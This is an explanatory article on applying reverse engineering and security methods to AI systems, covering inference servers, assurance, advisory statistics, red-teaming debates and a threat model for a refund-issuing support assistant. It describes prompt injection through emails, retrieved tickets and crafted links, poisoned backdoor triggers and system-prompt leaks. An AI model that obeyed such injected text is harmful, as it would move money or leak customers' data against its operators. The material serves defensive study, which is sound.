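# Applying cybersecurity skills such as reverse engineering to AI security and assurance

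## What is a deployed AI system made of, and what do security and assurance mean for it?

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems containing a machine-learning model. Its practitioners try to prevent theft of the model, leaks of the data people give it, and manipulation that makes it act against its owner or users. AI assurance is the related work of producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in a stated claim about such a system. A large language model, the kind of model behind most AI assistants, is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to predict text piece by piece. Many people in both fields learned their trade on ordinary programs, as reverse engineers or penetration testers. Their skills are in demand because the web servers, schedulers, databases and drivers that turn those numbers into a service are also ordinary software,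 with the same kinds of faults.

### One request, from the keyboard to the GPU and back

Suppose an employee opens her company's AI assistant in a browser, asks what the travel policy allows for a hotel in Lisbon, and tells the assistant to email the answer to her manager. The browser, which is the client, sends her request over an encrypted connection to an application programming interface (API), the address and message format that other programs use to reach the service. Code behind the API checks who she is and what she is allowed to do.

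The next component is the application code, which assembles the text that the model will process. It begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's task and tone. It then searches the company's documents for passages on hotels and pastes them in, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, it adds the employee's question. The model receives all of this as one continuous text, with no separation between data and instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. It allows prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's.

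The application passes the assembled text to an inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its replies. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, divides this work among several processes, according to its *Architecture Overview*. An API server process receives the request and runs the tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with an integer from a fixed list. An engine core process schedules the requests and sends work to the graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Each GPU has its own worker process, so a server that spreads one model over four GPUs runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

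Long before the employee typed anything, those workers loaded the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. For a model with 405 billion weights, vLLM gives a size of roughly 810 gigabytes, or about 50 gigabytes on each of 16 GPUs. The weights come with small files that hold the tokenizer's list and configuration settings, such as the number of layers and the code that should assemble them. All of these files are input to the engine, and a company often downloads them from strangers. Some file formats let a file determine what code runs on the machine that loads it.

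*FailSafe* (2025), a paper on keeping model servers running through faults, describes the two phases of the computation. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on everything before it. To avoid repeating the whole calculation for every new token, the engine keeps intermediate results in a KV cache. KV stands for "key" and "value", two lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and uses again when processing later tokens.

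This cache is large. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring the performance of model servers, its size for one request grows as T × L × d, where T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers and d the width of the model's internal representation. Take L = 80 and d = 8,192, with one key and one value per layer and two bytes per number. Each token then occupies 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, about 2.6 megabytes, and a text of 4,000 tokens fills more than 10 gigabytes. (Many recent models share keys and values within a layer and need only a fraction of this.)

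Since GPUs are expensive, the engine also processes many people's requests together. With continuous batching, the scheduler adds new requests between decoding steps, without waiting for the current group to finish. The employee's question may sit in the same GPU memory as questions from strangers. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the CPU schedules the work and places the data, usually without inspecting or changing the content, while most private data, including the KV cache, is on the GPUs. The CPU side still runs a lot of code. They count 146,000 lines in vLLM, which also loads 244 software libraries.

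In a large service, the cached data travels further. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of Alibaba's inference engine, describes a frontend that tokenizes the prompt and sends its length and cache keys (identifiers for finding stored work) to a master component. The master picks a worker based on how busy it is and how much of the prompt's beginning the system has already processed. The KV cache spans GPU memory, the worker's local memory, and remote and external storage. Anyone tracing where a user's words end up, or at least the numbers the model derived from them, has to follow all of those copies.

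After the model produces its tokens, the engine converts them back into text and streams the reply to the client. The employee also asked for an e-mail, so part of the model's output is a structured request naming a mail tool, a recipient and a message. The application code reads the request, calls the tool, and puts the result into the model's input for another round. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way, so that its output can cause actions such as sending mail or running code. As well as misleading its reader, as a plain chatbot can, an agent may send a message to the wrong person before anyone catches the error.

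### The vocabulary of security

Security practitioners commonly divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* follows NIST in defining them. Confidentiality means preserving the restrictions on who may see information, so the employee's question must not turn up in another customer's reply. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. An attacker trying to damage a company's reputation could violate it by swapping the weights for an altered copy that gives bad advice. Availability means timely and reliable access, which an attacker could deny to everyone else by sending enough very long prompts to fill the KV cache.

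Vassilev and colleagues adapt the scheme to generative AI. They replace the triad's confidentiality with privacy, and they count it as an integrity violation when an attacker makes a system produce output that serves the attacker's ends, even if every file on the server is intact. They also add misuse, in which someone circumvents the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. In that case the attacker may be the paying user, whom security engineers ordinarily protect.

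The terms for flaws are easier to explain with an ordinary program than with a model. A photo viewer, for example, might read a picture's width and height from the file and multiply them to work out how much memory to reserve, at one byte per dot. It stores the product in a 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 4,294,967,295. If the file lists the width and height as 65,536 dots each, the product is 4,294,967,296, one above the limit, and the stored number wraps round to zero. The viewer then reserves no usable space and copies the picture over whatever lies next in memory.

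Such a flaw is a vulnerability. NIST's *vulnerability* entry collects some twenty definitions from its publications, most of which describe a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An exploit is the input, program or series of steps that makes use of the vulnerability, in this case a picture file that somebody has prepared for the purpose. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. For the viewer, the patch would be a check that rejects impossible dimensions before the multiplication.

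Two public catalogues, CVE and CWE, keep track of such flaws. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that CVE has one record for each vulnerability in its catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same problem. The programme dates from 1999, and NIST lists the MITRE corporation as its maintainer and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency as sponsors. Vendors and researchers in many countries also assign identifiers. CWE catalogues types of weakness, which MITRE describes as underlying conditions that can lead to vulnerabilities in a variety of products. Integer overflow, the flaw in the viewer, has a single CWE number, but each product in which someone discloses an exploitable case gets its own CVE record.

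A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and the system should check them there. The API in the travel example is one such boundary. Two others are where the application reads a document that an outsider could have edited and where it acts on the model's output. Designers tend to overlook these two because neither involves an obvious network connection from an outsider.

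Information can leak without crossing any boundary drawn in a system's design. A side channel is a leak through something incidental, such as timing, message size or power use. The textbook example is a program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. It rejects every wrong guess, but takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker who times many guesses can recover the password.

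In software, "backdoor" has long meant a hidden way into a system, but in an AI model it means behaviour planted to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that an adversary has poisoned so that a square of white pixels produces the label the adversary wants. Such a classifier can perform normally on pictures without the square, in which case ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

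Whoever administers a machine can normally read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation and is meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. It usually comes with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the hardware is running. In NIST's definition, the signature covers a set of measurements held securely in the hardware, and the party that requested them validates both the signature and the measurements. A measurement here is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the software, and it changes if even one byte of the software changes.

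### How practitioners examine a program

Suppose now that the photo viewer is a commercial product and an analyst can't see its source code. Reverse engineering means working out what a finished artefact does and how it is built, without its source or design documents. The analyst has only the machine code, from which the compiler has usually stripped the programmer's comments and most of the names.

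In static analysis, she reads the program without running it. A disassembler turns the bytes back into processor instructions, and a tool such as Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free, also reconstructs an approximate version of the program in a language resembling C. She finds the function that opens a picture, follows the width and height through the code to the multiplication, and notices that the program doesn't check them first. Static analysis can reach code that rarely runs, but it is slow, and it misses code that a program unpacks only after starting.

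In dynamic analysis, she runs the viewer and observes it, preferably on an isolated machine. A debugger lets her pause at the multiplication and read the actual numbers, while other tools log the files the program opens and the network connections it makes. She learns for certain what happened in that run, but nothing about the paths the program did not take. Most analysts alternate between the two methods, using each to answer questions that come up in the other.

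A fuzzer automates part of the search by altering bytes in a few valid pictures and feeding the viewer many thousands of variants while checking for crashes and memory errors. Better fuzzers keep any variant that reaches code that earlier variants didn't reach, and alter it further. Eventually a variant may specify an absurd width and height. If a week of fuzzing finds nothing, the analyst has learned only that these variants caused no failure her tools could detect.

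How much the overflow matters depends on who supplies the pictures. The flaw is a nuisance if the owner opens only her own holiday photos, but it needs an immediate patch if a website runs the same viewer on files that strangers upload. Threat modelling addresses this question, ideally before any testing. A threat model is a statement of what is being protected, who might attack it, what they can do, and which attacks matter most. Shi and colleagues give a short example for a model server. In their basic design, they trust the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and assume that an attacker may control the inference engine. In a stronger variant, they use a TEE and no longer trust the operating system or hypervisor. They explicitly exclude side channels, attacks on availability and the correctness of the model's answers,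 so readers can judge whether those exclusions are reasonable.

Penetration testing examines a running installation rather than a program on its own. Testers try to break in, with the owner's permission and within limits agreed beforehand, and report how far they got. They may find that the viewer is up to date but the administrator's password is weak. A red team is a group that imitates an attacker, with permission, to find weaknesses. In conventional security it usually pursues a goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and the exercise tests whether the defenders notice. AI developers use the term more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws that include undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse, so an "AI red team" may work entirely by writing prompts, without testing any servers.

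### Security and assurance

All of these skills are good for showing that a flaw exists but much less good for showing that none does, and this is where assurance differs from security. Security is how well a system resists an adversary. Assurance, in a definition that NIST takes from an international standard, is the "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A system may resist every attack even though nobody outside it has such grounds.

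NIST describes a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "We take your privacy seriously" does not meet this definition. "From January to June, no machine in this service will keep the text of a prompt after it has sent the reply" comes much closer, because it could turn out to be false.

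Suppose two companies make this promise about their hosted assistants, and one keeps it while the other copies every prompt to a disk. A customer who types the same question to each receives the same answer, and she cannot find out which company is logging by questioning the model, because the logging happens in software around it. The honest company's service is secure with respect to this promise, but its customers have no better grounds for believing so than its rival's customers do. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the cloud service that runs the company's larger models, says that when a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, outside researchers generally cannot verify it. A single inspection would not be enough either, since the next software update might introduce logging by accident.

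Homomorphic encryption in principle lets a service compute on prompts while they remain encrypted, but the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024), its review of Apple's design, that the technique did not yet scale to large language models. The server must therefore handle readable text, and the evidence has to concern the server's software.

Apple's answer combines several of the pieces above. Each server attests to the software it is running. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log, and it cannot remove an entry undetected. It also promises to publish the software within 90 days. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match the log can read it. The load balancers that route the traffic are outside the trust boundary and have no key. Reverse engineers can then examine the published software for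 anything that stores a prompt. In October 2024, Apple released a security guide and tools to help them.

Trail of Bits called the design exceptional, but described the security and privacy of cloud models as an unsolved problem for an auditor who has access only to the model. Even with Apple's arrangement, attestation identifies the software a server is running but doesn't establish its quality. For example, attestation can correctly identify a release that has a logging bug. The customer still has to trust that the hardware signs only true measurements and that someone competent has read the code.

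## Which security methods carry over to AI systems, and where do they fall short?

An auditor who checks the code of Apple's servers for a logging bug doesn't need to know machine learning. Much of the security work on AI systems may not require it either. One way to find out is to count how many of the flaws reported in AI software are of familiar types.

### What people report about AI software

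Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub Security Advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source packages, for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "vllm". They found 295 advisories on 133 packages from January 2025 to January 2026 and counted their CWE labels, which classify flaws by type. Code injection, where a program lets outside input become part of the code it runs, was the most common, with 24 occurrences. Command injection, where the input becomes part of a command that the program issues, had 22. Unsafe deserialization, where a file can determine what code runs when a program loads it, also had 22. Cross-site scripting (19), path traversal (18) and SQL injection (11) were less common, and all three affected web applications long before language models existed. No single type dominated, since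 the advisories carried 99 different labels and code injection appeared in only about one in twelve.

The researchers read the documentation of all 133 packages found by the keyword search and judged that 33, with 35 advisories, had little or nothing to do with language models. They then drew 100 of the remaining 260 advisories at random. The same weaknesses were most common in this sample, and the researchers again found no class of implementation weakness specific to language models.

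Two researchers then labelled a sample of 100 of the 260 advisories by hand, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a foundation for software security. An advisory could receive several labels. Supply chain, meaning risk from third-party models, data, tools or software, applied to 44. Excessive agency, where a model has more permissions or freedom than is safe, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Before discussing their disagreements, they reached a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sampling error alone could move the prompt-injection figure by about six percentage points either way. The supply-chain figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because almost everything in a database of open-source packages is a dependency of other people's software.

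The overlaps between labels are more informative. Seven advisories combined prompt injection, excessive agency and improper handling of the model's output. In one, an attacker's text influences the arguments a model passes to a tool, the surrounding software doesn't check them, and the tool passes them to something that executes commands. The CWE label for such a flaw may be just command injection. That label is correct and identifies what the maintainer needs to repair, but the advisory has no field for how the attacker's text reached the command.

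Shifat and colleagues conclude that packages built around language models inherit conventional weaknesses rather than introduce new ones. The evidence is good for the code in those packages but much weaker for AI systems as a whole, because advisory databases are poorly suited to recording flaws in a model's behaviour. An advisory covers a package and a range of affected versions, and a model that people use through a company's website has neither. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of such a service usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed. Shifat and colleagues found no cases of misinformation or leaked system prompts in their hand-labelled sample, but they suspect that this may reflect what people report rather than what goes wrong.

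Another drawback of counting CWE labels is that a new class of weakness could be fairly common and still hardly appear in the counts, because people may not use the newer labels. MITRE's category for weaknesses specific to AI technology includes *CWE-1427*, which covers prompt injection and is open for use on real vulnerabilities. The entry dates from November 2024, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), so it was available throughout the period of the study. Yet at most three of the 18 advisories that the researchers labelled as prompt injection can have carried it, since it is absent from their list of pairings that occurred four or more times. Five of the 18 carried the old label for command injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing, has only 29 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection entry. MITRE also has a companion entry for software that fails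 to check a model's output, *CWE-1426*, but discourages people from applying it to real vulnerabilities.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability also depends on who is judging it. One of CIRCL's 29 entries is a flaw in a product called OpsTree REMS that lets a logged-in user get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt, and it has a CVE. But when the engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft's Copilot, including exposure of the system prompt through prompt injection, Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability, according to the security vendor TecnetOne.

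The study's conclusion has some independent support. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, the board's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive a CVE, and thinks most issues arise in applications rather than in models. But the group's members work with vulnerability reports, so, like the study, they have a limited view of problems that nobody thinks to report as vulnerabilities.

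### Should AI red teams and cyber red teams merge?

People who study red teaming have a similar disagreement. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that AI and cyber red teams should work together. Most of these researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, several at its Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT, a long-established centre for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws.

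Reviewers examined 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, noting which stages of an engagement each paper covered. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none of them reported the pre-engagement stage (agreeing goals and limits with the owner), scanning for reachable machines, vulnerability analysis, or exploiting ordinary software.

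The contrast is large, but some of it comes from how the papers were sorted. A paper counts as AI red teaming largely because it attacks a model, so we should expect most of the 99 to do so. Commercial teams also publish little of their work for clients. The review is good evidence that two groups of researchers write about different parts of the same system, but weaker evidence of what working teams test.

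The main argument is that attackers will use any route that works. Someone who wants the payroll records behind a company's AI assistant could get them by misleading the model or by guessing an administrator's password. A team that only writes prompts will miss the weak password, and a conventional security team that doesn't test the model will miss that it can be misled. Sinha and colleagues add that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. It is also possible to build a secure system from insecure parts if the right controls surround them.

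Some researchers think it would be cheaper to extend existing cybersecurity institutions than to build new ones for AI. Cyber red teams have written rules of engagement, disclosure procedures, and large tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas most open-source tools for AI red teaming are research code that nobody regularly maintains. Poor coordination has already allowed a known flaw to reappear. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

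The opposing view is that AI flaws differ in kind and need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Cattell and colleagues, who make this case in most detail, propose the term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope, because "vulnerability" covers only what an attacker can exploit. For example, a model that an independent auditor certified as unbiased might later turn out to be biased against a group the auditor did not examine. The people affected would need to know, even though nobody had broken in and there might be nothing to exploit.

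Judging a report is also harder. A user who reports that a spam filter missed one message tells the vendor almost nothing, because everyone expects a filter to make mistakes. Even thousands of missed messages may lead only to a small update of the training data. An easy method for evading the filter, however, would count as a flaw. A collection of errors becomes a flaw somewhere between these cases, and a vendor has an obvious incentive to say that its system is operating within normal limits. Outsiders often can't check that claim. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to publish each model's intent and scope, and an independent panel to settle disputes. Other proponents of separation fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly.

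Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems are fundamentally different, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, because adversaries attack whichever component is easiest to exploit. This is convincing where there is an adversary, but it doesn't help with the biased model, which harms people without one. Sinha and colleagues also accept that AI causes psychological and social harms beyond the usual concerns of cyber red teams, and they advise bringing in psychologists or virologists where the engagement calls for it. A merged team that covered these harms would need criteria that cybersecurity lacks, and those criteria are much of what Cattell and colleagues are asking for.

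Current practice is an inconsistent mix of both positions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Google's bounty programme distinguishes four categories of prompt attack, accepts three, and sends content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier paper led by Longpre as a proposal for separate centres. However, the form that he and his colleagues have now built, with help from CERT and MITRE, takes reports of every kind, sorts them at the start, and can send one report to several organisations. A single intake with separate judging afterwards seems better, since the person who finds a problem often cannot tell at first which kind it is.

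Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree with Sinha and colleagues that too many AI red teams test a model instead of the system around it, but they also criticize cybersecurity. Red teaming goes back to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, and they think its purpose is to challenge a plan's assumptions, ideally before anyone commits to the plan. In their view, a team that starts work once the product exists starts too late, even if it finds many attacks. They want red teams involved in seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. For the travel assistant, a red team at the design stage might ask why the assistant needs to be able to email anyone outside the company. Removing that ability from the design is much easier than discovering later how to abuse it.

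CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a red team hired by a bank to show how a team's tools affect what it finds. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but they won't help it find out whether staff can be talked into handing over information, and may even give the team away. Similarly, a team testing an AI system with only a prompt generator will report problems with prompts.

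Majumdar and colleagues do not report a trial of their scheme, and it is so broad that an organisation might struggle to tell it apart from ordinary risk management. They also concede that applying cybersecurity methods to AI rests on an assumption that "may not hold", because AI systems vary in their behaviour and depend on their social setting.

### Four differences that affect the work

The first difference is that a model's failures are harder to trace to a cause. An analyst who finds the overflow in a photo viewer can point to the multiplication that caused it. When a model gives a harmful answer, she has the input, the output and billions of numbers, and usually no way to tell which of them caused the answer. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional testers also work on black boxes, such as programs without source code. Reverse engineering can recover much of such a program's design,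 but a trained model follows rules that nobody wrote. Without a known cause, an analyst also can't tell whether a repair has fixed the problem or only the examples she tried.

Chance also complicates testing, because an inference engine normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier tokens, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a tester who tries the attack ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 attempts without a success, and the result applies only to that prompt under those conditions. Testers can often report a conventional patch test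 as pass or fail, but here they need to report the attack's success rate and the number of attempts.

Fuzzing is harder to apply to AI models because their failures are harder to detect. A tester can find faults in a photo viewer by looking for crashes and memory errors, but a model that gives dangerous advice keeps running normally. A person or another program has to judge each reply, and those judgments are sometimes wrong.

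Vassilev and colleagues identified the lack of separation between instructions and data as a source of prompt injection. SQL injection exploits a similar fault in older software, where text that a customer types into a form becomes part of a database command. The standard fix is to send the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no separate channel that reliably prevents data from being treated as instructions. Microsoft (2025) explains that developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language at the time of use, and that this ability gave rise to the new attacks.

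MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* attributes the weakness to the way a product constructs its prompts, which causes the model to confuse outside input with the developer's directives. "Neutralization" is a little misleading because it is a term from SQL injection, where a programmer can list the characters that have a special meaning and make them harmless. No such list exists for prompts, because any ordinary sentence may act as an instruction. Careful prompt construction can reduce the confusion, but it is not the complete fix that the name might suggest.

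The most serious difference is that many AI flaws have no patch. One check before the multiplication fixes the photo viewer. For a model, Cattell and colleagues list retraining, changing the architecture or redefining what the model is for, all of which are slow and may not work. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Researchers have studied these in image classifiers for more than ten years but have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

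Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity professionals already have to manage flaws they can't patch. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces that another program can detect by timing, creating a side channel that can leak passwords. Processors get much of their speed from this prediction, so designers can't simply remove it. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. Its basic design lets a network announce addresses that belong to someone else, but it is very hard to replace because the whole internet depends on it.

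In both cases, the industry blocks specific attack routes where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and uses several layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They would treat an unpatchable problem as a class of weakness, as CWE does, and each product in which it causes harm as a separate vulnerability that needs its own record and mitigations.

Microsoft patched one flaw in Copilot, but the assistant remained open to prompt injection. The security firm Varonis found that a crafted web link could make Copilot leak a user's data, and Microsoft patched that route in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* (2026) reports that a researcher named Måløy described an attack on Copilot for Word that spreads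 from one victim to the next, even though there was no full fix. He withheld the exact wording of the attack and argued that organisations could at least take precautions once they knew about it.

The comparison with Spectre and BGP shows that a flaw can be unpatchable and still belong to cybersecurity, but layered defenses may not protect AI systems equally well. Exploiting Spectre generally requires running code on the victim's machine, and other networks can often see a false BGP announcement. An attacker may only need to send an e-mail to attack an AI assistant that reads incoming messages.

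Layers also help much less when they share a weakness. Suppose each of two filters stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same inputs fool both, 10% do, and the second filter adds nothing. Two filters built on similar language models could easily be closer to the second case. A rule in ordinary code that lets the mail tool write only to colleagues fails for different reasons than a model does, so it is a more useful second layer. Sinha and colleagues similarly urge designers not to depend on a perfectly secure model. They thought in 2025 that AI systems, unlike BGP, were not yet locked into insecure designs, but this becomes less true as companies deploy more assistants with broad permissions.

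### Which skills transfer

The table sorts the main skills of a security practitioner by how much of each survives the move to AI systems.

| Skill | Transfer | What it involves in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and fuzzing the serving software | Direct | Injection, path traversal and unsafe deserialization have the same causes and the same repairs |
| Testing accounts, networks and permissions | Direct | A weak administrator password is as dangerous as in any other service |
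| Agreeing rules of engagement | Direct | The owner and the team fix the scope, the limits and the plan for disclosure before testing |
| Threat modelling | Needs adapting | Documents, model output and the paying user all become possible sources of attack |
| Dynamic testing | Needs adapting | The tester repeats each attempt and reports a success rate with the number of attempts |
| Fuzzing a model's behaviour | Needs adapting | Someone or something has to judge each reply, because bad output causes no crash |
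| Reverse engineering | Needs adapting | Existing tools work on the engine and its file formats, but find no human design in the weights |
| Separating commands from data | Missing | Language models have no reliable counterpart to the standard repair for SQL injection |
| Patching and confirming the repair | Missing for many model flaws | Teams limit what the model can do and close individual routes of attack |
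| Deciding what counts as a flaw | Missing for model behaviour | Vendors and researchers have no agreed point at which expected errors become a defect |
| Using mature, shared tools | Missing for whole systems | Few maintained open-source tools test the model together with the software around it |

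## How do you build a threat model for an AI system?

Threat modelling works much the same way for an AI system as for any other. A team lists what it wants to protect, diagrams how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries, and writes down what it expects attackers to be able to do. It then looks for threats at each boundary, ranks them, chooses controls, and records the risks it has decided to accept. The diagram for an AI system differs because ordinary text can be a source of commands and the model doesn't reliably follow its instructions.

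### A customer-support assistant

Suppose an online shop connects a language model to its support mailbox. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches internal documents and order records, writes replies, and can issue refunds of up to $50 without human approval. The shop rents the model from an outside provider.

The team begins by listing the assets. These include money, customers' addresses and orders, the supplier prices in internal documents, and the keys the assistant uses to access the mailbox and the payment system. The shop also wants the assistant's answers to be correct and the mailbox to keep working. The log of the assistant's actions is also an asset, because without it nobody could reconstruct how a bad refund happened.

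The next step is to draw the data flow. An email arrives, and the application copies its text into a prompt. The application searches the documents and past support tickets, adds what it finds, and sends everything to the provider. The model returns a draft reply, a refund request or both. The application passes the request to the payment system and the reply to the mail server, then stores the exchange as a new ticket. Designers easily leave that last step out of the drawing, but it means that text from a stranger's email can appear in search results months later.

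The drawing has six trust boundaries. Outside text enters the prompt through the email and the search results. The model's output crosses into the refund tool and outgoing mail. Customer data leaves the company for the provider, and staff log in to change the assistant's settings.

A threat model should specify what attackers can and can't do. Here, anyone can email the shop any number of times at almost no cost and learn by trial and error what produces a refund. The sender may be a real customer with a real order. Senders can't log in to the shop's systems or edit its documents, but their emails become tickets. The team also allows for a criminal who steals an administrator's password. It leaves out intelligence agencies because the shop has nothing they want, and it writes down this decision so that colleagues can object.

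### What STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list contribute

Teams usually work from a checklist rather than listing threats from memory. One such checklist is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. It lists six things that can go wrong at any point in a drawing of the system: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. At the email boundary, an example of spoofing is a stranger writing in a customer's name. An example of repudiation is a refund that nobody can explain because the log omits the search results given to the model.

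STRIDE gives broad coverage because the team asks the same six questions about every part of the system. It is less helpful for understanding how attacks on models work. Prompt injection, for example, starts as tampering with the model's input and can end as elevation of privilege, when the sender of an email in effect gains the assistant's power to pay refunds. A team that had never heard of prompt injection could go through all six categories without thinking of it. STRIDE also assumes an adversary, so it does not lead the team to consider that the model might misread the refund policy on its own.

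The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications fills much of that gap. Its 2025 edition lists prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many search systems store documents), misinformation, and unbounded consumption. The misread policy falls under misinformation, and the entry on excessive agency gives the team reason to ask whether the assistant needs to issue refunds at all. But the list covers common risks in LLM applications, and it has no separate entry for a stolen administrator's password. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents.

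MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, arranged by their aim at each stage, from reconnaissance through gaining access to causing harm, with case studies. MITRE revises it often and has added techniques against agents. It helps the team see how an attacker might combine steps, such as testing what the assistant will reveal, then planting text in a ticket and waiting for a search to retrieve it. It is less useful for accidents, and the team can't learn from ATLAS or the other two which threats matter most to the shop.

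### Ranking the threats

One simple way to rank threats is to multiply the chance that each happens within a year by the loss if it does. The shop and the figures below are illustrative. The last column shows the expected loss after adding one control, ordinary code between the model and the refund tool. The code checks that the order belongs to the sender's address and has not already been refunded, pays only to the original card, and stops automatic refunds at $500 a day.

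| Boundary | Threat | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to prompt | Instructions in emails obtain refunds that are not due | 60% | $40,000 | $24,000 | $1,800 |
| Output to outgoing mail | A reply includes other customers' data | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Email to prompt | A stranger poses as a customer and gets order details | 30% | $30,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
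| Staff to settings | A criminal uses a stolen administrator's password | 3% | $300,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Search results to prompt | Text planted in an old ticket distorts later replies | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Output to refund tool | The model misreads the policy or refunds twice | 90% | $5,000 | $4,500 | $2,700 |
| Company to provider | A breach at the provider exposes prompts | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
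| Email to prompt | A flood of long emails blocks the mailbox | 25% | $8,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The $40,000 in the first row is the loss if fraudsters share a working method and obtain 800 refunds of $50 over six days before anyone notices. The daily cap limits the loss over six days to $3,000. The team leaves the chance at 60%, because the cap doesn't make the model harder to mislead, and 60% of $3,000 is $1,800. Refund fraud drops from first place to last, and the total falls from $77,500 to $53,500. The code is worth having if it costs less than $24,000 a year to build and run.

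The leak of other customers' data now comes first, so the next control should probably restrict each search to records belonging to the person who wrote. That, too, is a rule in ordinary code. (Defences inside the prompt and the model are the subject of a later section.)

The order is only approximate. If the chance of a leak were 25% rather than 20%, it would have headed the list from the start, and no one at the shop can estimate the chance that precisely. Multiplying probability by loss also ranks a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance equally when their average losses match. A stolen password and a stranger posing as a customer both come to $9,000, but the stolen password could cause a $300,000 loss that might close the shop, so its owners could reasonably deal with it first.

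Finally, the team records the risks it accepts. It can't inspect the provider's systems, so it accepts the risk in that row until the contract comes up for renewal, with a named manager responsible. It also lists the changes that would require it to revisit the analysis, such as a higher refund limit or a new tool.

### Theft of a frontier model's weights

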